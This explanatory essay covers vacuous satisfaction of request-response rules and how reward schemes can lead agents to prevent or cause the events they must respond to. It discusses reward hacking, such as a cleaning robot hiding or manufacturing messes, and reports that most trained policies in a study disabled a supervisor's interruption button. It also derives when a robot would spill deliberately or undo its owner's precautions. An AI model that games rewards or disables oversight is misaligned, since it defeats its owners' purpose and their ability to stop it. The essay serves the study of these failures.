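# When rewarding a response gives an agent reason to cause the event it responds to

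## How can an agent satisfy "when X happens, do Y" by doing nothing?

Many tasks are conditional. A waiter comes when a guest calls, and a cleaning robot picks up dirt when dirt appears. The event that makes the task apply is the trigger, and the action the task then requires is the response. If the trigger never occurs, the agent can't fail to respond to it, so the task counts as fulfilled even if the agent does nothing. Computer scientists call this vacuous satisfaction.

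Vacuous satisfaction is mostly a nuisance for testers when a system merely waits for events. It becomes an incentive problem when the system can affect whether the trigger occurs, because the system can then satisfy the rule by preventing the trigger instead of responding well to it. Designers who notice this often give credit only when the trigger occurs and the system deals with it, which can give the system a reason to cause the trigger.

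### Agents, rewards and rules about time

In "Intelligent Agents", chapter 2 of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. People, robots and programs all qualify. An outside authority sets the standard of success, which they call the performance measure.

Reinforcement learning measures an agent's performance with a number called reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the state and the action. A reward function assigns a reward to each step. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for picking actions, and its return is the total reward it collects over an episode. Reinforcement learning methods search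 by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return, and the designer's intentions affect that search only through the rewards.

A conditional task spans several steps, since the response may come long after the trigger. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such requirements. *G p* means that p holds at every step from now on, *F p* means that p holds now or at some later step, and *p → q* means "if p, then q". Roboticists use LTL to specify tasks. In an example from the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a robot must keep visiting two offices, check the break room at least once, and never enter the conference room while people are in it.

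The standard conditional rule is G(request → F grant), which means that at every step, if a request occurs, a grant occurs at that step or later. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (Aiba, Waga and colleagues, 2025) lists error handling, commercial transactions and communication protocols among the rule's uses.

| Run, step by step | Does the rule hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, request, nothing, grant | yes | a grant follows the request |
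| request, grant, request, nothing | no | no grant follows the later request |
| request, request, grant | yes | the single grant comes after both requests |
| nothing, nothing, nothing | yes | no step contains a request |

The last row follows from the meaning of the arrow. "If p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is equivalent to "not p, or q". The rule is therefore true at any step where a grant follows or no request occurs.

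A rule that matches responses to requests more strictly can still be satisfied when no requests occur. Aiba and colleagues point out that the plain rule can miss a designer's intention, as when a customer puts two coins into a vending machine and gets one item. They sort request-response rules into six types according to how responses must match requests. One of the stricter types pairs every request with exactly one later response and allows no extra responses. A run with no requests and no responses also meets this condition, because there are no requests to pair and no extra responses.

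### How engineers learned to detect empty passes

Vacuous satisfaction first attracted attention in model checking, where a program explores every possible run of a system and either confirms that a rule holds in all of them or produces a run that breaks it. In 1994, Beatty and Bryant noticed that a design could pass simply because the "if" part of a rule never came true, and they named the problem antecedent failure. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about a fifth of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design (quoted in Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*). In the IBM group's experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real fault in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

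Beer and colleagues' test replaces part of the rule and checks the system again. Replacing "F grant" with "false" in G(request → F grant) gives G(request → false), which means "no request ever occurs". If the system also satisfies this stricter rule, it would have satisfied the original even without any grants.

Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to richer logics. In their version, part of a rule does not affect the verdict if the checker returns the same answer whether that part is replaced with "true" or "false". If the part appears only once, testing this takes little more than an ordinary model check. When the pass is not vacuous, the check can also return an interesting witness, a possible run of the system in which that part makes a difference. Here, that would be a run in which a request occurs and a grant follows.

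People trained in logic still write rules that nothing could fail. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, surveyed users with a working knowledge of temporal logic and asked them to formalise English sentences. One sentence required a vehicle's speed to exceed 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One respondent wrote, in effect, that at some moment in those 30 seconds, *if* the speed is above 100, then it stays there for 20 seconds. A parked car passes, because any moment at or below 100 makes the "if" part false and the whole condition true. A car that is above 100 for the full 30 seconds also passes, because it meets the condition at the first moment.

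Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues (2025) found in *LASA* that existing methods of generating hardware checks with language models also often produced vacuous ones, and they built a filter from the vacuity tests in the model-checking literature.

An engineer who has seen this a few times wants to see the trigger occur before trusting a pass. This is harmless in model checking because the design is fixed and receives no reward, and the engineer only needs to know that a run with a request exists. A non-vacuity requirement is any addition to a task that withholds full credit unless the trigger occurs or could occur. These requirements range from keeping the trigger possible to making it happen, and the difference matters a good deal once the requirement applies to an agent.

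### Agents that keep the trigger from occurring

Trigger avoidance means preventing or suppressing the trigger so that no response is required. Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of 1 for every episode in which the rule holds. If k requests arrive and granting each one takes time or energy worth c, an agent that grants them all nets 1 − kc. If suppressing the requests takes a one-off effort worth s, an agent that suppresses them nets 1 − s. The agent therefore does better by suppressing requests whenever s is less than kc. If suppression takes no effort, this holds whenever granting requests takes any effort at all.

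Researchers in reactive synthesis encountered the same problem in a setting without learning. A synthesis tool takes an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the system must provide, and builds a controller for which "assumption → guarantee" always holds. The assumption plays the same role as the request in the earlier rule, so a controller can satisfy the implication by making the assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes this outcome as "quite undesirable".

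Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that tools regularly produce such controllers, and give an example. Two robots share a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows on the left and right, so the robots can only change rows in the middle. The controlled robot must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. The tool is allowed to assume that the other robot keeps returning to the lower left and upper right, which guarantees that it will always clear the middle eventually. A sensible controller waits for the other robot to pass and then crosses.

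The synthesis tool slugs produced a different controller. Once the other robot has gone up, the controlled robot moves into the lower left corner and stays there permanently. The other robot can then never return to that corner, which makes the assumption false, so the controller satisfies the specification even though its robot has stopped doing its job. If the other robot does not set off at once, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage instead, with the same result.

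Majumdar and colleagues added a condition they call non-conflictingness, which requires that the environment still have some way to meet its obligations at every point. With this condition, their algorithm returns the controller that waits and crosses, and its running time grows no faster with problem size than before. The condition keeps the trigger possible but does not reward its occurrence.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, examined the policies of trained agents in small grid worlds where he could compute the best possible result exactly. In one of them, FrozenLake, an agent crosses ice to a goal without falling into holes. Bacchiani added the clause G(act → F reset), which requires an agent that steps on a square marked "act" to later visit one marked "reset". Two eight-move routes reach the goal safely. One visits both squares and the other never touches "act",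 but both satisfy the full rule and earn the same task reward, so the map gives an agent no reason to prefer either route.

In Bacchiani's experiment, the reward scheme affected how often agents satisfied the rule without the reset clause making a difference. He trained 50 policies under each of three schemes and measured the share of each policy's successful runs in which this happened. When agents were rewarded only at the end of an episode, for satisfying the whole rule, 44 of the 50 policies had a higher share than other policies with comparable results, and the average excess was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding graded credit for progress towards satisfying the rule lowered the share by 0.17 relative to comparable policies, and the ordinary task reward made no clear difference. The experiment used only one small map, but the result held when he changed the size of the reward and when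 he used a second learning algorithm.

In a taxi task with the clause "after a maintenance warning, visit the maintenance stop", every policy under every scheme avoided the warning. Bacchiani attributes this to the layout of the task, since agents that had learned only to carry passengers also avoided the warning.

Taking another route around a square harms nobody, but the behavior in a third test from the same study is more worrying. In Safe Interruptibility, a grid world published by DeepMind, a supervisor's interruption may stop the agent on its way to the goal, and a button on the map disables the interruption. Of 50 policies that Bacchiani trained on the task reward alone, 47 took the button. All 47 would have satisfied the rule "when the supervisor interrupts, stop" because they had disabled the interruption. Policies whose reward depended on a formula forbidding the button never took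 it. They satisfied that formula in half of their episodes, the most possible given the random interruptions.

### The robot that closes its eyes and the robot that makes work

The opposite worry is trigger manufacture, in which an agent causes the trigger in order to collect credit for the response. The standard example is a cleaning machine. In 1995, a year after Beatty and Bryant described antecedent failure, Russell and Norvig considered an agent that vacuums a dirty floor, and offered the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift as a plausible performance measure. They warned in a footnote that some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. The owner wants to know how clean the floor is, but that is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt in the bag.

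*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both kinds of conduct with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot might close its eyes if it is rewarded for not seeing any messes, or make messes to clean if it is rewarded for cleaning them. It might also cover messes with something it cannot see through, or hide when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new kinds of mess. Amodei and colleagues class all of this as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well on the formal objective while defeating its purpose. They trace the closed eyes to the robot's imperfect view of the office, which leads designers to reward it for what it sees.

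They list the two failures as separate examples, without presenting one as the result of fixing the other. But if a designer finds the robot with its eyes shut, the obvious next step is to reward it for the messes it cleans, which is the measure Russell and Norvig's footnote had warned against.

Both texts are thought experiments, and neither reports a machine that behaved this way. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) turns part of the story into an experimental environment, a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and one bin. The agent can vacuum up a patch and carry it to the bin, or lay a rug over it. The agent learns from a reward that rises in the same way whether it picks the dirt up or covers it. A second score, for the designer's intended task, rises only when dirt reaches the bin. The environment can show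 an agent hiding dirt but not creating it, because no action adds dirt.

### Spills, requests and drills

Whether preventing or causing the trigger is a fault depends on what the trigger is. G(trigger → F response) has the same form for a fire, a customer's call and a fire drill, so a designer cannot tell from the formula alone which behavior to discourage.

Preventing harmful events such as fires, leaks and spills is good. A building that never burns satisfies "when a fire breaks out, put it out" vacuously, and any sensible owner would give credit for that. The problem to guard against is concealment, which removes only the record of the harm and leaves the harm in place, as the rug in the cleaning grid does.

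Legitimate requests are different because the trigger indicates that somebody needs something. An agent that suppresses the request leaves the need unmet, as when the office robot hides from the staff or a policy disables its supervisor's means of interrupting it. Soliciting requests is also bad, because an agent could break things, or pester people into asking for help they don't need, and then collect credit for helping. The designer wants the agent to respond to each natural trigger, meaning one that would have occurred whatever the agent did, but can't tell from a log of requests which triggers were natural.

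The two kinds of trigger can be very closely linked. Suppose a hospital patient presses a call button when in pain. A nurse can reduce the number of calls by preventing the pain, which is good nursing, or by unplugging the button, which is neglect. Either would earn a perfect score on a performance measure that counts unanswered calls.

Sometimes people should cause a trigger deliberately to test the response. A fire drill, for example, checks whether people know the exits without waiting for a real fire. Bacchiani similarly advises that when a trained policy has satisfied a clause by never meeting its condition, testers should add scenarios that force the condition to arise, since nobody has yet seen what the policy does then. It matters who arranges the scenario. A tester can learn how well a robot cleans by scattering a known amount of dirt, but a robot that supplies its own dirt can pick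 the kind it cleans most easily, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a spill it did not arrange.

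## Which ways of demanding the trigger reward an agent for causing it?

A designer who finds a cleaning robot avoiding messes can require messes in several ways, but only some of them give the robot a reason to spill something. Suppose the robot works for ten steps, and at each step a mess appears on its own with probability 0.1. The robot can also spill something itself, or seal off the floor so that no mess appears. No step has more than one mess. For now, assume that the robot cleans any mess at once, and ignore any effort or penalty involved in spilling, sealing and cleaning.

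| Demand | Robot that only waits | Robot that spills at every step | Robot that seals the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run contains a mess, and a clean-up follows every mess: F mess ∧ G(mess → F clean), where ∧ means "and" | succeeds with probability 0.65 | always succeeds | always fails |
| Messes keep recurring in a run without end: GF mess | always succeeds | always succeeds | always fails |
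| At least one possible run contains a mess | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Each cleaned mess earns 1 | expects to earn 1 | earns 10 | earns 0 |
| The score is the probability of a clean-up, given a mess | scores 1 | scores 1 | has no score |

If every run must contain a mess, a robot that waits for one fails in about 35% of ten-step runs, however well it cleans, because the chance that no mess occurs is 0.9¹⁰. The robot can remove this risk by spilling once, and it can wait until the last step to decide. If it spills on the tenth step only when the first nine have passed without a mess, it succeeds every time and spills in about 39% of runs. So this demand rewards trigger manufacture, but never more than one mess per run.

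Trained agents respond to a clause of this kind. On the FrozenLake map, where stepping on a square marked "act" is the trigger, Bacchiani trained 50 policies on an objective that required a visit to the square and 50 on an objective that forbade it. The ordinary task return was the same either way. Every policy learned to satisfy its objective, so all 50 in the first group set off the trigger. The trigger could not occur any other way on that map, so the experiment can't show whether agents would choose to cause the trigger rather than wait for it.

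A theorem from the same study helps explain what the extra clause does. When the reward depends only on whether a run satisfies the rule, a policy that is certain to satisfy a strict rule is also optimal under any looser rule that the strict one implies. Spilling and then cleaning is therefore already optimal under the plain rule G(mess → F clean), tied with waiting and with sealing the floor. Adding "F mess" lowers the scores for waiting and sealing but doesn't change the score for spilling and then cleaning.

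The recurring demand, GF mess, rewards a robot for causing a mess on runs that end, as most training runs do. It looks harmless in the table because a robot that waits forever will see messes forever. The formula requires that at every step a mess occurs now or later. Since no steps follow the last one, a run that ends satisfies the formula exactly when there is a mess at the final step. A robot that spills at the end satisfies it every time, compared with one time in ten for a robot that waits.

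Rewarding the robot for each mess it cleans sets no limit on its total reward. The robot that waits for messes expects one reward, while the robot that spills collects ten, and a longer shift widens the gap. Only what the robot loses by making and cleaning up messes can deter it from spilling.

### Easy messes and hard ones

Scoring the robot on the probability of a clean-up given a mess looks like the best of the five. The robot gets no credit for idleness or for the number of messes it cleans, since a robot that cleans everything scores 1 whether it meets one mess or fifty. But this method has a problem when some messes are harder to clean than others.

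Suppose a long shift brings ten natural messes, five of crumbs and five of oil. The robot always cleans up crumbs but removes oil only half the time, so it cleans 7.5 of the ten on average and scores 0.75. If it scatters ten more lots of crumbs, it cleans 17.5 out of 20 and scores 0.875. If it instead prevents four of the five oil stains, it cleans 5.5 out of six and scores about 0.92. In general, the robot raises its score by causing any mess that it cleans with a probability above its current score, and by preventing any mess that it cleans with a probability below it.

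Unlike blocking an oil leak, blocking hard requests doesn't help the owner. A nurse judged on the share of calls answered well scores best if the patients with the most difficult problems can't reach the button and patients with easy problems ring often.

The designer must also choose a default score for runs with no mess, where the score is zero divided by zero. If the default is 1, the robot can get a perfect score by sealing the floor, which is vacuous satisfaction again. If the default is 0, the robot needs a mess in every run to score above 0, so it again spills something on the last step. Dropping runs without a mess from the average avoids both problems, but lets the robot choose which messes count.

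### Requiring only that a request be possible

The weakest demand in the table is that at least one possible run contain the trigger. Its most developed form is non-vacuous synthesis, a method in reactive synthesis. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) describes the method as automatically adding examples, derived from the formula's syntax, to the specification to force the tool to produce a non-vacuous solution.

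The examples come from the replacement test used in model checking. For G(request → F grant), the test yields two strengthened formulas. One is "no request ever occurs". The other, obtained by replacing "request" with "true", is GF grant, which means that grants keep occurring regardless of requests. A run that violates either strengthened formula is an interesting witness.

The tool must then build a system in which every run satisfies the original rule and, for each strengthened formula, at least one run breaks it. Ordinary LTL can't express the second condition, because an LTL specification applies to every run, so the method uses a somewhat richer language. A constraint solver looks for a suitable system with a limited number of states. For each witness, it has to mark a path through the system and number the states on it so that the numbers fall until the path reaches a point that counts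 towards the goal. The falling numbers prevent the solver from offering a path that circles forever without reaching such a point.

The developers' running example is an arbiter that serves two clients. Each client's request must eventually lead to a grant for that client, and the arbiter may never grant to both at once. The smallest correct system has two states and alternates between the clients, so both keep getting grants whether or not they ask. With the witnesses required, the tool returns a system that can stay with one client for as long as the other doesn't ask. If nobody asks, this system keeps granting to client 2 forever. A further round, with up to four states, produces a system that avoids these endless unrequested grants.

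Each round keeps all the input sequences that already give an interesting witness and adds more. The process does not always end in a single best system, because some specifications have several rival best systems and others allow an endless series of larger and less vacuous ones.

Since nobody can measure a user's intent directly, the developers removed some clauses from three complete arbiter specifications. They then ran non-vacuous synthesis on what remained to test whether it could recover the deleted requirements.

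| Arbiter | Intended behaviour | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Next" | grant in the next step if, and only if, the client asked | 3 |
| "Full" | grant eventually to each client that asks, and never needlessly | 4 |
| "Pnueli" | keep the grant up for as long as the request is up | 1 |

In all three cases, the resulting system satisfied the complete specification, including the clauses the tool was not given. Three small arbiters are weak evidence for a claim about intent, and the developers say that success is not guaranteed. A designer of learning agents would be more interested than I am here in how the systems improved. The new systems made fewer unrequested grants, and none of them produced more requests.

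The systems could not have produced any requests, because requests are inputs and only the environment sets the inputs. For the strengthened formula "no request ever occurs", the witness is any run that contains a request. Every system has such a run, since the environment can send any sequence of inputs, so every system passes that part of the check. Only the other part constrains the system, by discouraging grants that nobody requested.

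### When the system can change its own inputs

This protection no longer holds in a Markov decision process, where a labelling function usually assigns to each state the set of statements that are true in it. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024), which trains agents to follow LTL instructions they have not seen before, defines labels this way. The label "mess" then applies to any state with dirt on the floor, whoever put it there, and the robot's actions help determine which state comes next.

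So the requirement that a mess be possible is no longer met automatically. In a home where dirt appears naturally, it still does what the designer wants, because a robot that waits passes and one that seals the floor fails. In a spotless laboratory, a robot can pass only if it might spill something itself. A one-in-a-million chance is enough, so the requirement gives the robot only a slight incentive to make a mess.

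Demanding that some possible run contain a mess is also hard to implement, because whether such a run exists depends on the whole policy, and a learner usually receives its reward one run at a time. A designer who rewards messes in the sampled runs has switched, perhaps without noticing, to demanding a mess in every run.

Almagor and Kupferman (2020), in *Good-Enough Synthesis*, call an input sequence hopeful if some output sequence would satisfy the specification with it, and they require the system to succeed only on hopeful sequences. One of their specifications requires infinitely many steps with both a request and a grant, and infinitely many with neither. No system can guarantee that, since the requests may never come. A system that grants exactly when there is a request is still good enough, because it succeeds whenever success is possible.

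This gives a sensible reading of F mess ∧ G(mess → F clean) for the cleaning robot when messes are inputs. A sequence without messes is not hopeful, so the robot neither fails nor gains anything on it. It has to clean up on every other sequence. In the worst case, finding such a system is no harder than ordinary synthesis. However, the user can no longer infer from the system's success that the specification held, so Almagor and Kupferman add monitors that report when the specification is certain to hold or can no longer hold.

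Almagor and Kupferman also consider degrees of success, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The environment controls the doors of a building and the robot controls its own movements. Let A be the share of rooms with an open door and G the share of rooms that the robot cleans. They list several ways to combine A and G into a score: an implication, which takes the larger of 1 − A and G; a difference, 1 − (A − G); and the ratio G/A. The following table applies them to a building with ten rooms.

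| Doors open | Rooms cleaned | Implication | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the robot can't control the doors, each score fairly measures how well it handled the building it was given. If it can move them, it can raise its scores by changing which rooms are open. Where it would have cleaned three of four open rooms, it can shut three doors, clean the one room still open, and improve all three scores with a third of the work. It can also raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.9 by opening and cleaning six more rooms that are easy for it. These are the same two moves, blocking hard triggers and causing easy ones, that raised the conditional score for crumbs and oil.

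Almagor and Kupferman's version for random environments, which samples only hopeful inputs, is safe for the same reason as the rest of their method: it assumes a known distribution over input sequences that the system cannot change. The same calculation could be applied to a Markov decision process, but this assumption would not hold there.

### What an automaton pays for

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at each step, but an LTL rule is satisfied or violated only by a whole run. The usual solution is an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels as they arrive and tracks progress on the task. Some of its states are accepting, and a run satisfies the rule if the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) builds a reward from this accepting condition, and many later methods do something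 similar.

The automaton for G(request → F grant) needs two states, "nothing pending" and "pending". It starts in "nothing pending", which is the accepting state. The last two columns below give two ways of attaching a reward to the automaton.

| State before | Labels at this step | State after | Reward for having nothing pending | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing pending | no request, or a request and a grant together | nothing pending | 1 | 0 |
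| nothing pending | a request and no grant | pending | 0 | 0 |
| pending | no grant | pending | 0 | 0 |
| pending | a grant | nothing pending | 1 | 1 |

Over ten steps without a request, an agent earns 10 if the designer rewards the state "nothing pending" and 0 if the designer rewards the answering step. With one request at step 3 and a grant at step 5, it earns 8 under the first scheme and 1 under the second. If it solicits a request every other step and grants each one on the next step, it earns 5 under either scheme. Rewarding "nothing pending" therefore gives the agent no reason to solicit requests, since it earns the maximum of 10 without any and each request that has to wait lowers its total. When the designer rewards the answering step instead, the agent can earn more by soliciting requests.

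Under the second scheme, a request granted at once earns no reward because it never puts the automaton into "pending", so the agent does better by making people wait one step. Two requests in a row followed by one grant earn only one reward, so the agent also does better when requests are spaced out. More fundamentally, requiring the answering step to happen infinitely often makes the rule stricter, because requests then have to keep coming even though nobody wrote GF request.

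Recent methods mostly reward visits to an automaton's accepting states. Jackermeier and Abate's objective gives 1 for each visit and 0 otherwise. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses a reward function of the same form and describes it as a reward for finishing the task, which fits a robot arm that has to reach a target. For a request-response rule, though, the automaton is in an accepting state before anything has happened, so an agent that never sees a request still gets the reward.

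*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) presents two kinds of monitor. The Boolean kind gives a reward of 1 in accepting states. The quantitative kind lets a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1, and rewards the agent with the current value of the whole formula. The value of "if a then eventually b" is the larger of 1 minus the value of a and the highest value that b reaches from then on, and "always" takes the lowest value over all steps. If the trigger, a, stays at 0 throughout, every step has the value 1 and so does the formula, so an agent that never meets the trigger gets the maximum reward. If a peaks at 0.3 and b stays at 0, the value is still 0.7, so an agent can also earn a fairly high reward by keeping the value of a low.

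When the rule is a plain conditional, none of these methods rewards an agent for causing the trigger. They tend to favour avoiding it, and the designer has to add a clause to reverse that. The strength of the reversal can depend on how the method discounts future rewards, which has nothing to do with logic.

Suppose the formula is GF mess, the run is endless, and each reward is multiplied by 0.9 for every step that passes before it arrives. If every mess counts as a visit to an accepting state, a robot that waits for natural messes expects a total reward of 1, while a robot that spills at every step gets 10, although both satisfy the formula with certainty. Jackermeier and Abate discuss an alternative, eventual discounting, which shrinks the reward with each visit to an accepting state but not with the steps in between. Both robots then get 10, because both make infinitely many visits and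 waiting doesn't reduce the reward.

Jackermeier and Abate nevertheless chose to discount every step, since they wanted agents that finish tasks quickly. This is reasonable for their tasks, because an agent instructed to keep returning to a blue zone is supposed to get itself there. But the formula for "keep visiting blue" has the same form as the formula for "messes keep occurring", so the form alone doesn't distinguish events the agent should bring about from events it should deal with.

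### Must somebody rob the man you ought to help?

Philosophers encountered this distinction in deontic logic, which studies what follows from claims about obligation. In its standard system, O p means that p ought to be the case, and if p entails q, then O p entails O q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) derives this rule from the system's basic axioms. The rule seems harmless. For example, if you ought to return the car with a full battery, you ought to return the car.

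The Good Samaritan paradox, which goes back to Arthur Prior in 1958, shows what can go wrong. Jones ought to help Smith, the victim of a robbery. Suppose we write this as O(Jones helps Smith ∧ a thief has robbed Smith). The part in brackets entails that a thief has robbed Smith, so by the rule, a thief ought to have robbed Smith. An online textbook chapter, also called *Deontic Logic*, derives this in two lines.

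The formula F mess ∧ G(mess → F clean) has the same structure. It entails F mess, so anything that satisfies it must include a mess. A philosopher who derives that the robbery ought to happen concludes that something is wrong with the translation. An agent trained on the conjunction can't dismiss the mess as a translation error, because the mess is part of what earns the reward.

Sometimes a duty does give a person reason to bring about the condition it mentions. Someone who must use a clean knife and has only a dirty one should wash it. "You must help a robbed man" has a similar form, but it gives no one reason to cause a robbery. Whether a condition is part of the duty or only determines when the duty applies depends on the subject matter, not the grammar.

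An obvious repair is to apply the obligation to a conditional, O(robbery → help). This no longer gives anyone a duty to rob Smith, but it is too weak, because the opposite conditional can be obligatory too. Smith ought not to be robbed, and "there is no robbery" entails "if there is a robbery, Jones walks on by", since an "if" statement with a false condition is true. By the same rule as before, it ought to be that if there is a robbery, Jones walks on by. This is the problem of vacuous satisfaction, and a designer faces the same choice between the conjunction and the conditional.

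Conditional obligation avoids both results. Deontic logicians write O(help | robbery), and on an early account by Bengt Hansson this is true when Jones helps in all the best worlds that contain the robbery. It doesn't follow that the robbery ought to happen, because the best worlds overall contain no robbery. It also doesn't follow that Jones may walk by, because he doesn't do so in any of the best worlds that contain the robbery.

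As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, defenders of this kind of conditional obligation often let it yield an actual duty only once the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can now change it. They do so because James Forrester's example from 1984 makes it hard to accept that the condition only has to be true. If Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. Suppose Doe is going to kill her. If truth were enough, he would have a duty to kill her gently, although he could still leave her alone. The thief has already robbed Smith, so Jones must help. Similarly, the robot must clean up a mess already on the floor, but it has no duty arising from a mess it could still decide not to make.

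The obligation O(help | robbery) rests on a ranking of all worlds, although its notation imitates conditional probability and so closely resembles the score for clean-ups given a mess. Any sensible ranking places a floor that stayed clean above one that somebody dirtied and then mopped. The score uses no such ranking and compares messes only with other messes, so a robot can raise it by covering the floor in crumbs.

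## When does causing the trigger pay better than waiting for it?

A robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may gain by making them, depending on how large the reward is, how much it loses by spilling, and how often messes appear on their own. A Markov decision process with two states, a clean floor and a dirty one, is enough to calculate exactly when it gains.

On a clean floor the robot has three actions:

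- It can wait, which is free. A mess then appears by the next step with probability p.
- It can guard the floor, by locking away the paint, say. This costs g, and no mess appears.
- It can spill something, which costs c and makes a mess certain.

When the floor is dirty, the robot cleans it in one step. It earns R for cleaning, spends effort k, and loses d because the mess was there, so each mess and its clean-up bring a net reward of N = R − k − d. In the earlier ten-step example the robot cleaned up at once, but here cleaning takes its own step, so even a robot that spills whenever it can makes a mess only every other step.

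These losses affect the robot's choice only as far as they reduce its reward. If a spill ruins a carpet and nobody subtracts the damage from the reward, d is zero for the robot, however much the carpet cost the owner.

### The average reward of each policy

The natural measure for a robot that works indefinitely is its long-run average reward per step. In *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*, Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020) define this as the expected total reward over the first T steps, divided by T, as T grows without limit. Whether the floor starts out clean or dirty doesn't affect this average, because the contribution of one extra mess shrinks to zero as T grows. We can also ignore robots that choose randomly between waiting and spilling, because some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal. That leaves three policies to compare.

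A robot that always guards pays g at every step and never sees a mess, so its average is −g.

If a robot always waits, a mess takes 1/p steps on average to appear and one more step to clean. Each cycle lasts (1 + p)/p steps on average and yields N, so the average per step is pN/(1 + p).

A robot that always spills has a cycle of two steps that brings N − c, so its average is (N − c)/2.

The next table uses p = 0.1, c = g = 1, k = 2 and d = 1, and varies only the reward for cleaning.

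| R | N | Guard | Wait | Spill | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −1 | −0.27 | −2 | wait |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | wait |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.09 | 0 | wait |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 0.18 | 0.5 | spill |
| 10 | 7 | −1 | 0.64 | 3 | spill |

Guarding beats waiting when −g > pN/(1 + p), which means N < −g(1 + p)/p. Spilling beats waiting when (N − c)/2 > pN/(1 + p). Multiplying both sides by 2(1 + p) and collecting the terms in N gives N(1 − p) > c(1 + p), or N > c(1 + p)/(1 − p). The threshold for guarding is never above zero and the threshold for spilling is never below it, so the robot

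- guards if N is below −g(1 + p)/p,
- spills if N is above c(1 + p)/(1 − p),
- waits if N lies in between.

With the numbers in the table, the thresholds are −11 and about 1.22. The robot therefore starts to spill once R, the reward for cleaning, exceeds about 4.22. It would guard only if R were below −8, so no positive reward gets it to lock up the paint. With R = 0, it would guard only if the penalty d were more than 9 per mess.

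The change at the upper threshold is abrupt. As a designer gradually raises R from 0 to 4, the robot keeps waiting, and the floor is dirty in one step out of eleven. At R = 5 the robot spills instead, and the floor is dirty in one step out of two.

### How much a mess is worth to the robot

We can explain the thresholds by how much better off the robot is with a mess in front of it than with a clean floor. Let this difference in expected future reward be h, and the robot's average reward per step be v. In a step that starts with a dirty floor, the robot earns N instead of the usual v and leaves the floor clean, so h = N − v. For a robot that waits, v = pN/(1 + p), so h = N/(1 + p).

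Spilling raises the chance of a mess from p to 1, which is worth (1 − p)h to the robot, and it costs c. Guarding lowers the chance from p to 0, which is worth −ph, and it costs g. Setting each gain equal to its cost gives the two thresholds again. (This is the Bellman optimality equation, the standard condition for an optimal policy, written out for two states.)

At R = 10 the optimal robot averages 3 units of reward per step, so h is 7 − 3 = 4. The robot would give up as much as 4 units of reward to have a dirty floor instead of a clean one.

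### Refusing free prevention

Suppose the robot can guard the paint cupboard without effort by locking it. The guarding robot then averages 0 and the waiting robot averages pN/(1 + p), so the robot leaves the cupboard unlocked whenever N is positive. It doesn't start to spill paint itself until N reaches c(1 + p)/(1 − p).

In the example, this covers rewards between 3 and 4.22. At R = 4, the owner would have to give the robot at least 0.09 in extra reward per step to get it to turn the key. At R = 10, in a building where spilling is impossible, the minimum would be 0.64 per step. The robot would also gain by undoing other people's precautions, for instance by unlocking the cupboard after the owner locks it.

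This is easy to overlook because an observer who counts spills will count none. With a badly set reward, the robot loses its incentive to prevent spills before it starts to cause them. Even at that earlier stage, its owner can't count on it to mention a dripping tap.

If an action reduces the robot's reward by e and leads to a mess with probability q, a robot that always takes it averages a reward of (qN − e)/(1 + q). Guarding has q = 0, waiting has q = p and e = 0, carelessness has q between p and 1, and spilling has q = 1. The action earns more than waiting when N(q − p) > e(1 + p).

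Suppose the robot can fill its buckets to the brim, which takes no extra effort and doubles the chance of a mess to 0.2. At R = 4 this earns 0.17 per step, against 0.09 for ordinary waiting and 0 for deliberate spilling, so the robot has a reason to be careless even though it has no reason to spill on purpose. If carelessness also saves effort, e is negative and the robot gains from it even when N is slightly below zero. The extra messes are not natural triggers, since a careful robot would not have had them.

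### Rare events are the most tempting to cause

Both thresholds depend on how often messes occur naturally. For c = g = 1:

| Chance of a natural mess, p | Robot guards if N is below | Robot spills if N is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −101 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | −11 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | −3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | −2.11 | 19 |

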